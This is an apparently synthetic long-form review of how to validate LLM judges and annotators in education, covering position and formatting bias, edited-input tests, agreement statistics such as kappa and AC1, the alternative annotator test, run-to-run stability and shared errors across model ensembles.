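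A judge with a small net bias can still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. If it picks the first answer in both orders for 13% of pairs and the second in both orders for 11%, its net bias is only one point, but swapping the answers reverses 24% of its verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when judges had to choose one of two summaries, swapping them reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate, and its net bias was only 3.7 points in Norman and colleagues' test, though on a different task. A team that uses a model for comparative judgement of students' answers should run every pair in both orders and report the reversals.

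Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length, but they tested this with one prompt on one benchmark. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had models from 2024 and 2025 choose between answers and expanded versions of them. Llama 3.3 chose the longer version much more often, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one.

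Formatting had a larger effect. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favored an answer with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human comparison is small, but the gap makes it less likely that the judges were simply rewarding readability. A teacher who accepts both typed notes and plain paragraphs would want to repeat this test on the model that marks them.

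### Student answers and student groups

The best educational example, Walsh and Ivan's *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026), tests both kinds of change. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 answers to questions about situations such as two friends clashing over a group project. Their system uses GPT-5 models to extract features from an answer and a regression to turn these into a score from 1 to 5. The score is meant to measure personal and professional skill, so spelling and sophisticated writing should not affect it.

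The original answers scored 3.11 on average. Restating the scenario made them 77% longer but barely changed the average score (3.12), and repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgemental raised it to 3.28. Random typing errors made little difference until they affected about 35% of characters.

To change the construct, the researchers paired each answer with a different question. The average fell to 1.69 when the new question tested another skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. Some credit may be fair, since an answer can show collaboration without addressing the right scenario. Swapping a whole answer is a crude edit, and removing one good idea would be a harder test. The averages may also hide individual scores that rose and fell. Both authors work for the company that runs the assessment. About 80% of the students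 described themselves as native English speakers or equivalent, so the results provide little evidence about other students.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects of style. They wrote answers to 60 questions and rewrote each with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to ignore these differences in style. Informal language still lowered essay scores by 1.90 points out of 10 with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Scores in maths and programming barely changed, even for answers like "boom x = 4".

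The essay results are harder to interpret than the maths results, because rewriting an argument in slang may also make it less precise. The dataset was small, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves. Walsh and Ivan's system also used newer models and a regression fitted to human ratings, so its better results don't show that a prompt alone would do as well.

Removing students' names does not rule out group bias. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) shows ChatGPT giving the same third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt called the student "White" instead of "Black", though this single demonstration could reflect chance variation between runs. The paper also cites work by Hardy that found racial bias in LLM ratings of teaching even though the models were not given the teacher's race. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) notes that LLMs can infer students' identities from their writing.

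A test for differential error should include edits to dialect, checked by people who speak it, and compare how often the label changes for different groups of students. It should also cover ordinary differences in how people talk. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 cases where LLM and human ratings of interview replies differed widely. Ten involved short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the model tended to rate lower than people did, and another 19 involved unexplained terms from the speaker's community. These were the worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, but short answers and local vocabulary are common in tutoring too.

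When it is hard to change a response's length without changing anything that should affect its score, a team with human scores can subtract them from the LLM scores and regress the difference on length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated ratings of language learners' requests, in which the researchers had built a length bias. The bias did not show up in the paper's other reliability and agreement checks, but in the regression, the LLM score rose by 0.23 scale points relative to the human score for each standard deviation of length. This method cannot detect a preference for length that the human raters share.

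### Whether models notice a change in meaning

Most tests of judges still omit construct edits. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), for example, covers seven surface biases, including authority and verbosity. Chen and colleagues did test construct edits, changing scientific claims so that they went further than their evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, such as changing "some" to "all", and others made it more certain, such as deleting "may".

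Three people checked the direction of the edits, and 246 of the 288 construct edits passed. The team then set each model's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of surface edits. On average, the seven models kept their verdict after 94.5% of surface edits but changed it after only 31.9% of construct edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%. Edits that widened scope changed verdicts more often than edits that increased certainty, and removing a hedge changed only 21% of verdicts.

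These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and a less strict cut-off would have caught more real changes but also raised more false alarms. The invariance figure also excludes length because of the failed padding edits. The result still matters for education, where a small change often decides the label. For example, a student who writes that a drug "cures" a disease makes a different claim from one who writes that it "may help".

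### What a predictor can score from surface features

High agreement with human labels might not reveal this weakness, because surface features may be enough to reproduce many of the labels. Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much room a label set leaves for anything else:

VP(L; M) = a_hum(L; M) − a_imp(L; M)

VP stands for validation power, L is the label set and M is the input mode, meaning whether the rater sees one item or compares two. The human ceiling, a_hum, is the agreement that people reach with the labels, and a_imp is the best agreement reached by any of a fixed family of deliberately limited predictors. One predictor uses only length, another counts features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third uses short strings of characters. Both a_hum and a_imp should correct for chance.

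Suppose people agree with a set of scaffolding labels at a kappa of 0.80, and a predictor that uses only length reaches 0.70. Validation power, the difference between the two, is 0.10, and an LLM's kappa of 0.72 is almost no evidence that it recognises scaffolding. If the length predictor reached only 0.20, the same 0.72 would be much better evidence.

The researchers tested the limited predictors on public label sets used to evaluate LLM judges. On four sets of paired answers, the predictors picked the preferred answer 54.7% to 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set. The judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched 79% to 85% of those votes when ties were excluded. The samples differ, but surface features alone apparently get a predictor about half or more of the way from guessing to the judges' level.

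This does not prove that the judges relied on surface features, or that the voters were wrong to like longer answers. Chen and colleagues did not measure human ceilings for these sets, so they could not calculate validation power itself. In the clearest failure, the labels came from how the texts had been produced, and the predictors were right 99.6% of the time. An education company could create the same problem by asking an LLM to write "good" and "bad" tutor replies, then labelling each reply by the instruction that produced it. If the "good" replies are all longer, a model can score almost perfectly without recognising good tutoring.

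Attempts to control length can also create a bias toward shorter answers. RewardBench, another public set, limits the length of its preferred answers, so choosing the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time. Running the limited predictors on the finished labels is safer than assuming that such a control has worked.

### When several scores measure one thing

Rubric sub-scores raise a similar problem, because they may all follow one general impression. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, examined 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Three inexpensive LLMs gave each answer separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, and a total. The totals correlated with the teacher's grades at 0.785 to 0.815, but the sub-scores correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99.

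The variance inflation factor measures how much one sub-score overlaps with the others. It is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that sub-score's variation that the others predict. For Qwen's coverage score, the factor was 44.6, so the other two sub-scores predicted about 98% of its variation. DeepSeek's terminology score correlated with the teacher's grade at 0.65 on its own, but had a slightly negative coefficient in a regression predicting the grade from all three sub-scores. The other two scores already accounted for nearly everything that terminology could predict, so the negative coefficient probably does not mean that better terminology lowered grades.

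High correlations alone do not prove that a model confuses the dimensions, since students who cover a topic well often reason well about it. The teacher gave only one grade per answer, so there are no human sub-scores for comparison. A team could learn more from an edited-input test, replacing correct technical terms with vague words while leaving the argument intact, then checking whether the terminology score falls more than the reasoning score. Until a model passes such a test, a student should not take a low terminology score as a reason to study vocabulary.

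The LLMs' written comments also rarely diagnosed what students had misunderstood. Among answers that the teacher had graded 0 to 2, the teacher's comments mentioned a misconception 31.5% of the time and the LLMs' comments 5% to 7%. The researchers counted mentions with keyword searches, and the teacher's comments were over twice as long, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Whether the explanation accounts for the label

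Comments and rationales can make a label look better founded than it is. Thomas and colleagues' check tests simulatability, which is whether a reader can predict the verdict from the explanation. The tutoring company could remove the label from each explanation, along with any sentence that gives it away, and ask tutors to guess the label. A second group would guess from the turn alone. If both groups are right 80% of the time, the explanations add nothing. In a harder version, tutors see the explanation for one turn and predict the label for an edited version of that turn.

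An explanation can pass this test and still support a wrong label. Suppose the model flags "Can I tell you why we flip the sign?" and explains that the tutor is focusing on the reason for a step. Tutors who read that explanation would correctly predict the flag, but the flag is wrong because the tutor is offering to explain the step instead of asking the student to.

A plausible explanation doesn't show how the model reached its label. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented details to answers and found that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as written by an expert, and answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. Chen and colleagues report that these cues never appeared in the explanations given by the judges in this study, so someone who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the cues mattered.

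In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had LLMs rate teachers' feedback in transcripts of elementary maths lessons and, in a separate prompt, list the ten sentences that most influenced the rating. They then deleted these sentences one at a time and recorded each change in the score. If the sentences had influenced the rating, deleting them should have changed the score, but the effects were limited and inconsistent. For conventional models trained on the ratings, the researchers picked sentences with SHAP, a method that estimates each sentence's contribution from the model's behaviour. Deleting those sentences typically changed scores more.

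The comparison is not quite even, because SHAP explained a different kind of model and the LLMs chose their sentences separately from scoring. A long lesson may also contain so much similar evidence that deleting ten sentences changes little. But a team can still test a single turn by changing the feature that the model's explanation cites. If the explanation for flagging "Can you tell me why we flip the sign?" is that the tutor asked the student for a reason, the team can change who is asked and see whether the flag disappears.

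## Agreement diagnostics: what the pattern of disagreement shows

Editing a turn tests one suspected weakness at a time. To find weaknesses to test, the tutoring company can use its audit, in which each reviewed turn has one label from the model and one from the reviewers. Weighting the results to represent all 20,000 turns gives a table of four counts.

| | Reviewers: asks the student to explain | Reviewers: does not | Total |
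|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Model did not flag it | 540 | 17,460 | 18,000 |
| Total | 2,040 | 17,960 | 20,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases that both raters label the same way. Here it is (1,500 + 17,460)/20,000, or 0.948. Most of that agreement comes from turns that are clearly not requests to explain, such as "OK, next one". A model that never flagged anything would still have a raw agreement of 0.898 with the reviewers.

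### Different figures from one table

Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach if their labels had nothing to do with each other:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Raw agreement (p_o) is 0.948, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The model flags 10% of turns and the reviewers flag 10.2%. If they did so independently, they would both flag about 1.0% of turns and both leave about 80.8% unflagged, so p_e is about 0.818. Kappa is then (0.948 − 0.818)/(1 − 0.818), or about 0.71.

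Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement, p_e, differently. It assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they guess less when one label dominates. For two labels, p_e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of positive labels. Here q is 0.101, so p_e is 0.182 and AC1 is (0.948 − 0.182)/(1 − 0.182), or about 0.94.

So kappa counts most of the agreement on ordinary turns as chance, while AC1 counts most of it as real. Gwet wanted to avoid the very low kappas that can occur when raters agree on nearly everything but one label is rare. But a useless model can get a high AC1. One that never flagged a turn would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. Since the company cares about the rare label, kappa is the better summary here.

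Kappa can fall when a label is rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose the model still found 74% of real requests and wrongly flagged 2.8% of other turns, but only 1% of turns were real requests. Raw agreement would rise to 0.97 and kappa would fall to 0.32. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between collections with different shares of a label, even if the same model labeled both.

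Ordered ratings need a statistic that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Weighted kappa does this by penalizing each disagreement according to its size. In the common quadratic version, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. These penalties are unrelated to the sampling weights in the company's table. For a yes-or-no label, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa.

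Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and ordered or unordered labels. Alpha is also about 0.71 for the company's table.

| Statistic | Where it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Labels that are about equally common | Looks high for any rare label |
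| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered labels | Falls as a label becomes rarer, even if error rates stay the same |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and ordered ratings | Can be high with few exact matches |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, missing labels, ordered or unordered scales | Shares kappa's sensitivity to rare labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Very uneven labels, where agreement on the common label matters too | Can be high when a model misses every rare case |

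All of these statistics should come from the weighted table. In the unweighted sample of 600 turns, raw agreement is only 0.90 but kappa is 0.76.

### Locating the errors

Precision and recall for each label show whether the model's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. In the company's table they are 0.75 and 0.74, so the two kinds of error are about equally common. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use the gap between precision and recall as a warning sign. High precision with low recall means that the model uses a label too sparingly, and the reverse means that it uses the label too freely. They also pick out the label with the lowest F1, but only if an interval from resampling the documents shows that it is clearly worse than the next lowest.

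When a codebook has more than two labels, a confusion matrix shows which ones the model mixed up, with the reference labels as rows and the model's labels as columns. Tai and Li had Llama 3.3 sort 573 news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. Of the reports that people had coded as "other", the model labeled only 42% as "other", 30% as assassinations and 12% as terrorism. An average weighted by each type's frequency would have hidden this, since "other" made up 6.5% of the full collection. Codebooks for tutor talk often have a leftover category too, and it often has the vaguest definition.

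A team should make the same tables for each group of students or tutors, and compare precision and recall across groups before comparing kappas. A group of tutors that rarely asks for explanations will have a lower kappa even if the model makes errors at the same rate for everyone. Gaps in precision or recall are more worrying. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, point out that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a study if its errors are related to the variables the study compares.

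Every figure also needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval for the company's missed moves ran from about 310 to 930 in the corpus. Kappa would be 0.77 with 310 missed moves and 0.64 with 930, and this range ignores any uncertainty in the count of 1,500 correct flags.

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.71 would be disappointing if two tutors reached 0.90 on the same turns, but about as good as could be expected if they reached 0.70. A fair comparison measures the model's agreement with each reviewer separately, using the reviewers' original, independent labels. Adjudication corrects some of the individual reviewers' mistakes, so adjudicated labels are an easier target for the model than a single reviewer's labels are for another reviewer.

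Low agreement between human raters also suggests that the reference labels may be unreliable. *All that Glitters* (2024) notes that complex tasks in education often yield unreliable labels, which researchers still treat as ground truth. A model that closely matches such labels may have learned one team's labeling habits.

### Separating task ambiguity from model error

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Their method applies to ordered labels, such as a three-point rating of how far a teacher builds on what a student has said. An error of one step is a boundary error, and an error of two or more is a conceptual one. Once the reference labels are settled, people who had no part in making them label a small sample using the model's instructions. If these people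 make a given type of error on a share h of the items, and the model on a share m, the method divides the model's share as follows:

task-driven error = m × h/(h + m)

model-specific error = m × m/(h + m)

If the model is at least two steps off on 30% of items and people are that far off on 5%, about 4 of the model's 30 percentage points count as task-driven and about 26 as model-specific.

The researchers tested this on four education datasets, covering learning objectives, tutoring moves, teachers' responses to students and language learners' grammar. Two graduate students labelled 40 items from each. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, and nearly all of the improvement was in the model-specific part. The task-driven part changed by less than 1%, and different prompts barely affected it. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts do little to reduce ambiguity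 in the task itself.

That may well be true, but the formula alone would produce much the same pattern. If the model's error rate in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the task-driven part would fall only from 4.3 points to 4.0, because the human error rate would stay the same. The formula also does not account for whether people and the model were wrong about the same items. If they made equally many errors, it would attribute half of the model's errors to the model itself, whether the two sets of errors overlapped completely or not at all.

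If the text or the codebook is ambiguous, the model should depart from human labels on the same items that divide human coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) states this as a formal hypothesis, and the overlap is easy to check directly. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a project on educational dialogue, 38% of the sessions where the classifier disagreed with the human consensus straddled two categories, and human coders had also disagreed about those sessions.

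The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors is more useful than the split by source because it suggests what to try next. When rating teachers' responses, people mostly made boundary errors, and optimising the prompt with 200 more labelled examples gave the best results. On tutoring moves, people's errors were mainly conceptual, and better prompts helped little. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense to add examples near an unclear boundary and to rewrite the definition when people confuse labels that should be far apart.

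### Finding the cause

Someone eventually has to read the disputed cases. Tai and Li had a reviewer read five to ten documents for each major pattern of error, alongside the codebook, and sort each case in one of four ways:

- The codebook clearly supports the reference label, so the model is wrong.
- The codebook clearly supports the model, or similar documents have different reference labels, so the reference set is at fault.
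- The codebook is vague or contradicts itself, and clearer wording would fix it.
- Settling the case would require a new decision about what the construct means.

Coders confused "other" with "assassination" because of a fault in the codebook. Under one rule, they had to record an assassination whenever a body was found with marks of violence, whether or not anyone had singled the victim out. Tai and Li added the condition that the victim had been singled out, and gave "other" a positive definition. On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 (95% interval for the gain, 0.031 to 0.185). They left the definition of another weak label, government attacks on civilians, unchanged. Its recall was only 0.46, but rewording the definition to match the reference labels would have been pointless because near-identical reports had different ones.

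The higher F1 shows that the new wording helped the model reproduce the reference labels, but Tai and Li caution that it does not prove the wording right. A revision also does not always help other models. In their second collection, of statements about European summits, a change that raised another model's F1 for one label by 0.044 lowered Llama's by 0.029. A team should test a revised codebook on the model it will use, with cases it did not use in the revision.

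A team's own coders may never notice that a codebook is unclear, since they have settled the hard cases in conversation. The original coders of the summit statements reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who, like a model, had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) records such unwritten rules by turning disputed utterances into invented scenarios and asking experts to settle them. The experts see neither the transcripts nor the model's predictions, so they can't simply adopt the model's answers.

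A model that lacks context can make errors that look like poor judgement. In *From Tool to Teammate*, another 27% of the errors involved phrases such as "I don't understand", which could mean confusion or frustration depending on what came before. A transcript also leaves out what a classroom observer can see. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate transcripts of 87 observations in Hong Kong kindergartens on an established scale, and compared its scores with those of human raters. The scores agreed more closely on emotional support than on classroom organisation, which depends partly on what the children are doing while the teacher talks. A team could test whether the missing visual information explains the gap by asking trained raters to score the transcripts alone. If their scores moved towards the model's, a better prompt would be unlikely to help. Everyday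 lessons may be even harder to rate, because Fong and colleagues favoured clear recordings with a single teacher and left out 83% of the videos.

The tutoring session that Thomas and colleagues reproduce shows how much misaligned timing can lower agreement. Two coders marked signs of student error across 11 lines of speech and screen events. Each marked four lines, but only two of those lines were the same, which gives a kappa of 0.21. One coder marked the student's wrong answer, "17u", and the other marked the tutor's "Not quite" five seconds later. If marks within ten seconds of each other counted as a match, the coders would agree fully.

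In the other mismatch, one coder marked a tutor's question and the other marked a moment eight seconds later, when a student says "four" and then corrects it to "three". A time window wide enough to match these labels would probably go too far. The coders may have had different events in mind, in which case the window would hide a real disagreement. The team should choose the window before looking at the results and report agreement with and without it.

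| Likely cause | Pattern in the disagreements | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear codebook | People and the model split over the same cases, often at one boundary | New raters apply the written codebook without coaching |
| Missing context | Raters who saw the lesson agree with each other but not with the model | People label from exactly what the model saw |
| Misaligned segments | Raters mark similar events a few seconds or lines apart | Agreement recalculated with a time window fixed in advance |
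| Faulty reference labels | Near-identical cases have different labels | Fresh reviewers relabel them without seeing either label |
| Model error | People agree from the same material, and the codebook supports them | Edited inputs show which feature misleads the model |

### More than one label, or a doubtful one

Good raters sometimes disagree even when the codebook is clear and the context is complete, because one utterance can serve two purposes. For example, "Where did the 12 come from?" can be both a request to explain and a hint that 12 is wrong.

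Multi-label coding lets the rater record both readings. The team can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question with its own kappa, or use a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. *From Tool to Teammate* suggests multi-label coding for its ambiguous sessions. For the 22% of errors where the student's intent changed during the conversation, it suggests labelling single turns instead, since two labels on the whole session would not show when the change happened.

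Another option is to ask raters how sure they are. A tutor might give the label "asks the student to explain" a confidence of 0.9 for "Can you tell me why we flip the sign?" and 0.6 for the question about the 12. The team can test whether these ratings are informative by checking whether raters disagree more often on the turns they were unsure about. If they do, a researcher can repeat an analysis without the doubtful turns, or use the spread of raters' opinions as the model's target instead of a single label. If six out of ten tutors see a request to explain, a model that assigns that label a probability of 0.6 describes their views better than one that only outputs "yes".

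Both methods take more of the raters' time, and teams can use them to avoid finishing the codebook. A team should try to clarify the rule first and reserve multiple labels for cases where informed raters still disagree. It also has to decide in advance how to count a turn with two labels. A tutor's total requests to explain could change a lot depending on whether such turns count fully, by half or not at all.

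### Whether a model could replace an annotator

A company that is deciding whether to hire a fourth annotator or use a model needs a more direct comparison. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and the test proceeds as follows:

1. It leaves out one annotator and measures, for each item, how well that person's label matches the labels of the others. It does the same for the model's label.
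2. It calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. It checks whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the model. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
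4. It repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The procedure assumes that the remaining annotators' combined labels are a fair approximation of the truth. It also requires each person to label enough items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used 288 annotators who rated only ten pairs each, which was too little data per person for a meaningful winning rate.

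When a label is rare, the basic version of the test can pass a model that never assigns it. Suppose three expert tutors label 100 turns, agree on every one and flag ten. A model that flags nothing does as well as each tutor on 90 turns and worse on ten. The model therefore does at least as well as the tutor on a 0.90 share of turns, and the tutor does at least as well as the model on all of them, a share of 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2, so the model passes the comparison with all three tutors. Something similar happened in one of the original experiments. People gave summaries the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and the only model to pass on consistency was Mistral, the one that gave top marks about as often. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction for uneven labels, and anyone testing a rare label should use it.

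*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor published in November, deals with both problems. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. The annotators can differ from item to item. The margin shrinks as human agreement rises. In the example above, the humans agree perfectly, so the margin is zero and the model that never flags would fail.

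They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of 201 pairings with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough. In the one dataset with independently known answers, where the task was to name the object in a small image, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers.

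A pass is weaker evidence for high-inference labels. Like other agreement statistics, the test misses mistakes that people and models share. A model can also pass while representing only the majority. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. If people hardly agree, the standard is too low to be useful. Random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers advise against running the test when alpha is under 0.2. Calderon and colleagues likewise warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a model look good.

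In education studies, the strength of the evidence can be hard to judge from a single reported result. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on scoring students' answers in economics and medicine, found that at least one combination of model and prompt passed the original test for 90 of 103 scoring criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some combinations may have passed by luck, so a school that adopts one should test it again on new answers. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) reports a winning rate of 0.67 and concludes that the model's judgements "can be reliably trusted". A model gets that rate by winning against two of three annotators, after the allowance. This supports the much narrower claim that the model can replace one of those annotators on that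 task.

### Agreement and stability

None of these statistics show whether the model would give the same label on a second run. *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) tested this with videos of 12 primary classrooms and eight LLM endpoints (separate model services). Each endpoint rated every element of every lesson ten times on a World Bank observation scale, producing 8,618 ratings to compare with the consensus of certified experts.

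Repeated ratings varied substantially, and no model was highly reliable on every element. Agreement with the experts was moderate at best. The models with the steadiest scores were not consistently closer to the experts, and those that were closer often varied more from run to run. Twelve lessons are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that stable scores aren't necessarily accurate.

Averaging ten runs will bring the result closer to the right value if a model's ratings scatter around it. But if the model always rates quiet classrooms too low, averaging will make the ratings more consistent and still too low, so this problem needs a different remedy. The company should therefore report how often a label changes between runs separately from how often it is wrong.

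Repeating the same prompt also reveals only part of the instability in a model's results. Camuffo and colleagues distinguish variation across repeated runs of one set-up, across prompt wordings and across models. In their demonstrations on business texts, choices such as the model or prompt wording shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A model that gives the same output on every run can still be very sensitive to wording, so the team should try a few equivalent prompts before trusting its totals.

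### Reliability when people are learning

When a company scores people instead of single turns, it also needs to know whether the questions measure each person consistently. To estimate split-half reliability, a researcher divides the test in two, scores each person on both halves and correlates the scores. But in tutor training, people answer some questions before a lesson and some after it. A tutor who does badly at first and well later may have learned something, and the usual calculation can count that improvement as measurement error.

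Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models*, address this with a Rasch model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from the person's skill and the question's difficulty. They added a term for time:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + question effect + tutor's skill + effect of before or after the lesson

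They split the questions at random, fitted the model to each half and correlated the two sets of skill estimates. Since each half is shorter than the real test, they adjusted the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns a correlation of 0.63 into a reliability of about 0.77. They then averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The method works even when people answer different questions, which matters in online training, where people take different lessons.

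The data came from 985 college-student tutors who completed an average of 3.5 lessons out of 12. Each lesson had four multiple-choice questions and four open-ended ones, which GPT-4 scored as right or wrong. Reliability was 0.733 for the open-ended questions, 0.652 for multiple choice and 0.774 for both together. Reliability for a single lesson averaged 0.60, so a company should not judge a tutor by one lesson alone.

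By the Spearman–Brown formula, 3.5 lessons with a reliability of 0.60 each should have a combined reliability of about 0.84. The actual figure was 0.774, which suggests that the lessons measure partly different skills, though the calculation is rough because tutors took different numbers of lessons. The researchers' own analysis supports this, as it found one general skill across nearly all the lessons and some narrower ones, such as motivating students.

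In simulations with a known reliability of 0.875, the new method's estimates were within about 0.015 of that value. The adjustment for learning made only a small difference, up to about 0.02 at the largest simulated gains, and the tutors' real gains were much smaller. The method helped more when many answers were missing, although it slightly overestimated reliability when 10% to 30% of answers were missing.

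The higher reliability for open answers could partly reflect bias in GPT-4's scoring. If GPT-4 favoured long answers, tutors who write at length would score well on question after question, and reliability would rise. The figures also don't measure stability between runs, because the analysis used one GPT-4 score per answer, produced at the setting meant to make output most repeatable. Borchers and colleagues do show that the scored answers distinguish between tutors fairly consistently, which any label or score must do to be of much use for judging individuals.

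### Whether to set a fixed threshold

Borchers and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.70 as the usual minimum, and other researchers require a kappa of 0.80 before they use the labels. A fixed threshold lets readers compare projects and prevents a team that has spent months on labelling from justifying the use of poor data. If every team could argue that its construct is unusually subtle, careless work would be hard to reject.

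But fixed thresholds make results look more comparable than they are, because the same number means different things for different statistics. A reliability of 0.70 for a person's total score means that about 30% of the variation in scores is noise, while a kappa of 0.70 describes agreement on single cases. Even two kappas of 0.70 are hard to compare if one label is common and the other is rare.

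The acceptable level of agreement also depends on the construct and on how people will use the labels. Thomas and colleagues note that recommendations for kappa have ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. They cite one study in which human coders scoring open answers reached 0.55 to 0.93, and another in which experts and recent LLMs reached only 0.38 to 0.58 on tutoring moves. A kappa of 0.70 might be very good for confusion, but it would point to a problem for whether a tutor used the student's name, which should be easy to agree on. The use matters because random errors partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of turns, while a single wrong label can change one student's grade.

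The better argument for thresholds is that they make a team commit to a standard, and the team can set that standard without borrowing a number from another field. Before labelling starts, it can write down the minimum agreement it will accept for each label, based on how closely trained people agree and how much harm an error would do. It should also apply that minimum to the lower end of the interval around kappa. The tutoring company's kappa of 0.71 would just pass a minimum of 0.70, but it would have failed if the reviewers had found 14 missed moves among the 400 unflagged turns instead of 12. The interval runs from 0.64 to 0.77, so the company needs to review more turns before it can say whether the model meets the minimum.

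## Agreement among models and the risk of shared error

Human review is expensive, so the tutoring company might instead run two more models on its 20,000 turns and take a majority vote. The vote helps less if the models tend to make mistakes on the same turns.

### When a vote removes errors

The company's model missed an estimated 540 of 2,040 real requests to explain, or about 26%. Suppose two other models have the same miss rate, p. A majority vote of the three misses a request only when at least two of them miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 17%, so the number of missed requests falls from 540 to about 350. But if all three models miss the same 540 requests, the vote misses them too, and the models' perfect agreement on those turns would make the wrong labels look reliable.

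Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Two models that each miss 26% of the 2,040 requests would miss about 140 of the same requests if their errors were independent, and about 340 if the correlation were 0.5.

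Choosing a second model from a different developer may help less than expected, because the rate of shared errors depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between the models. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models on true-or-false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

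Larger panels of models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

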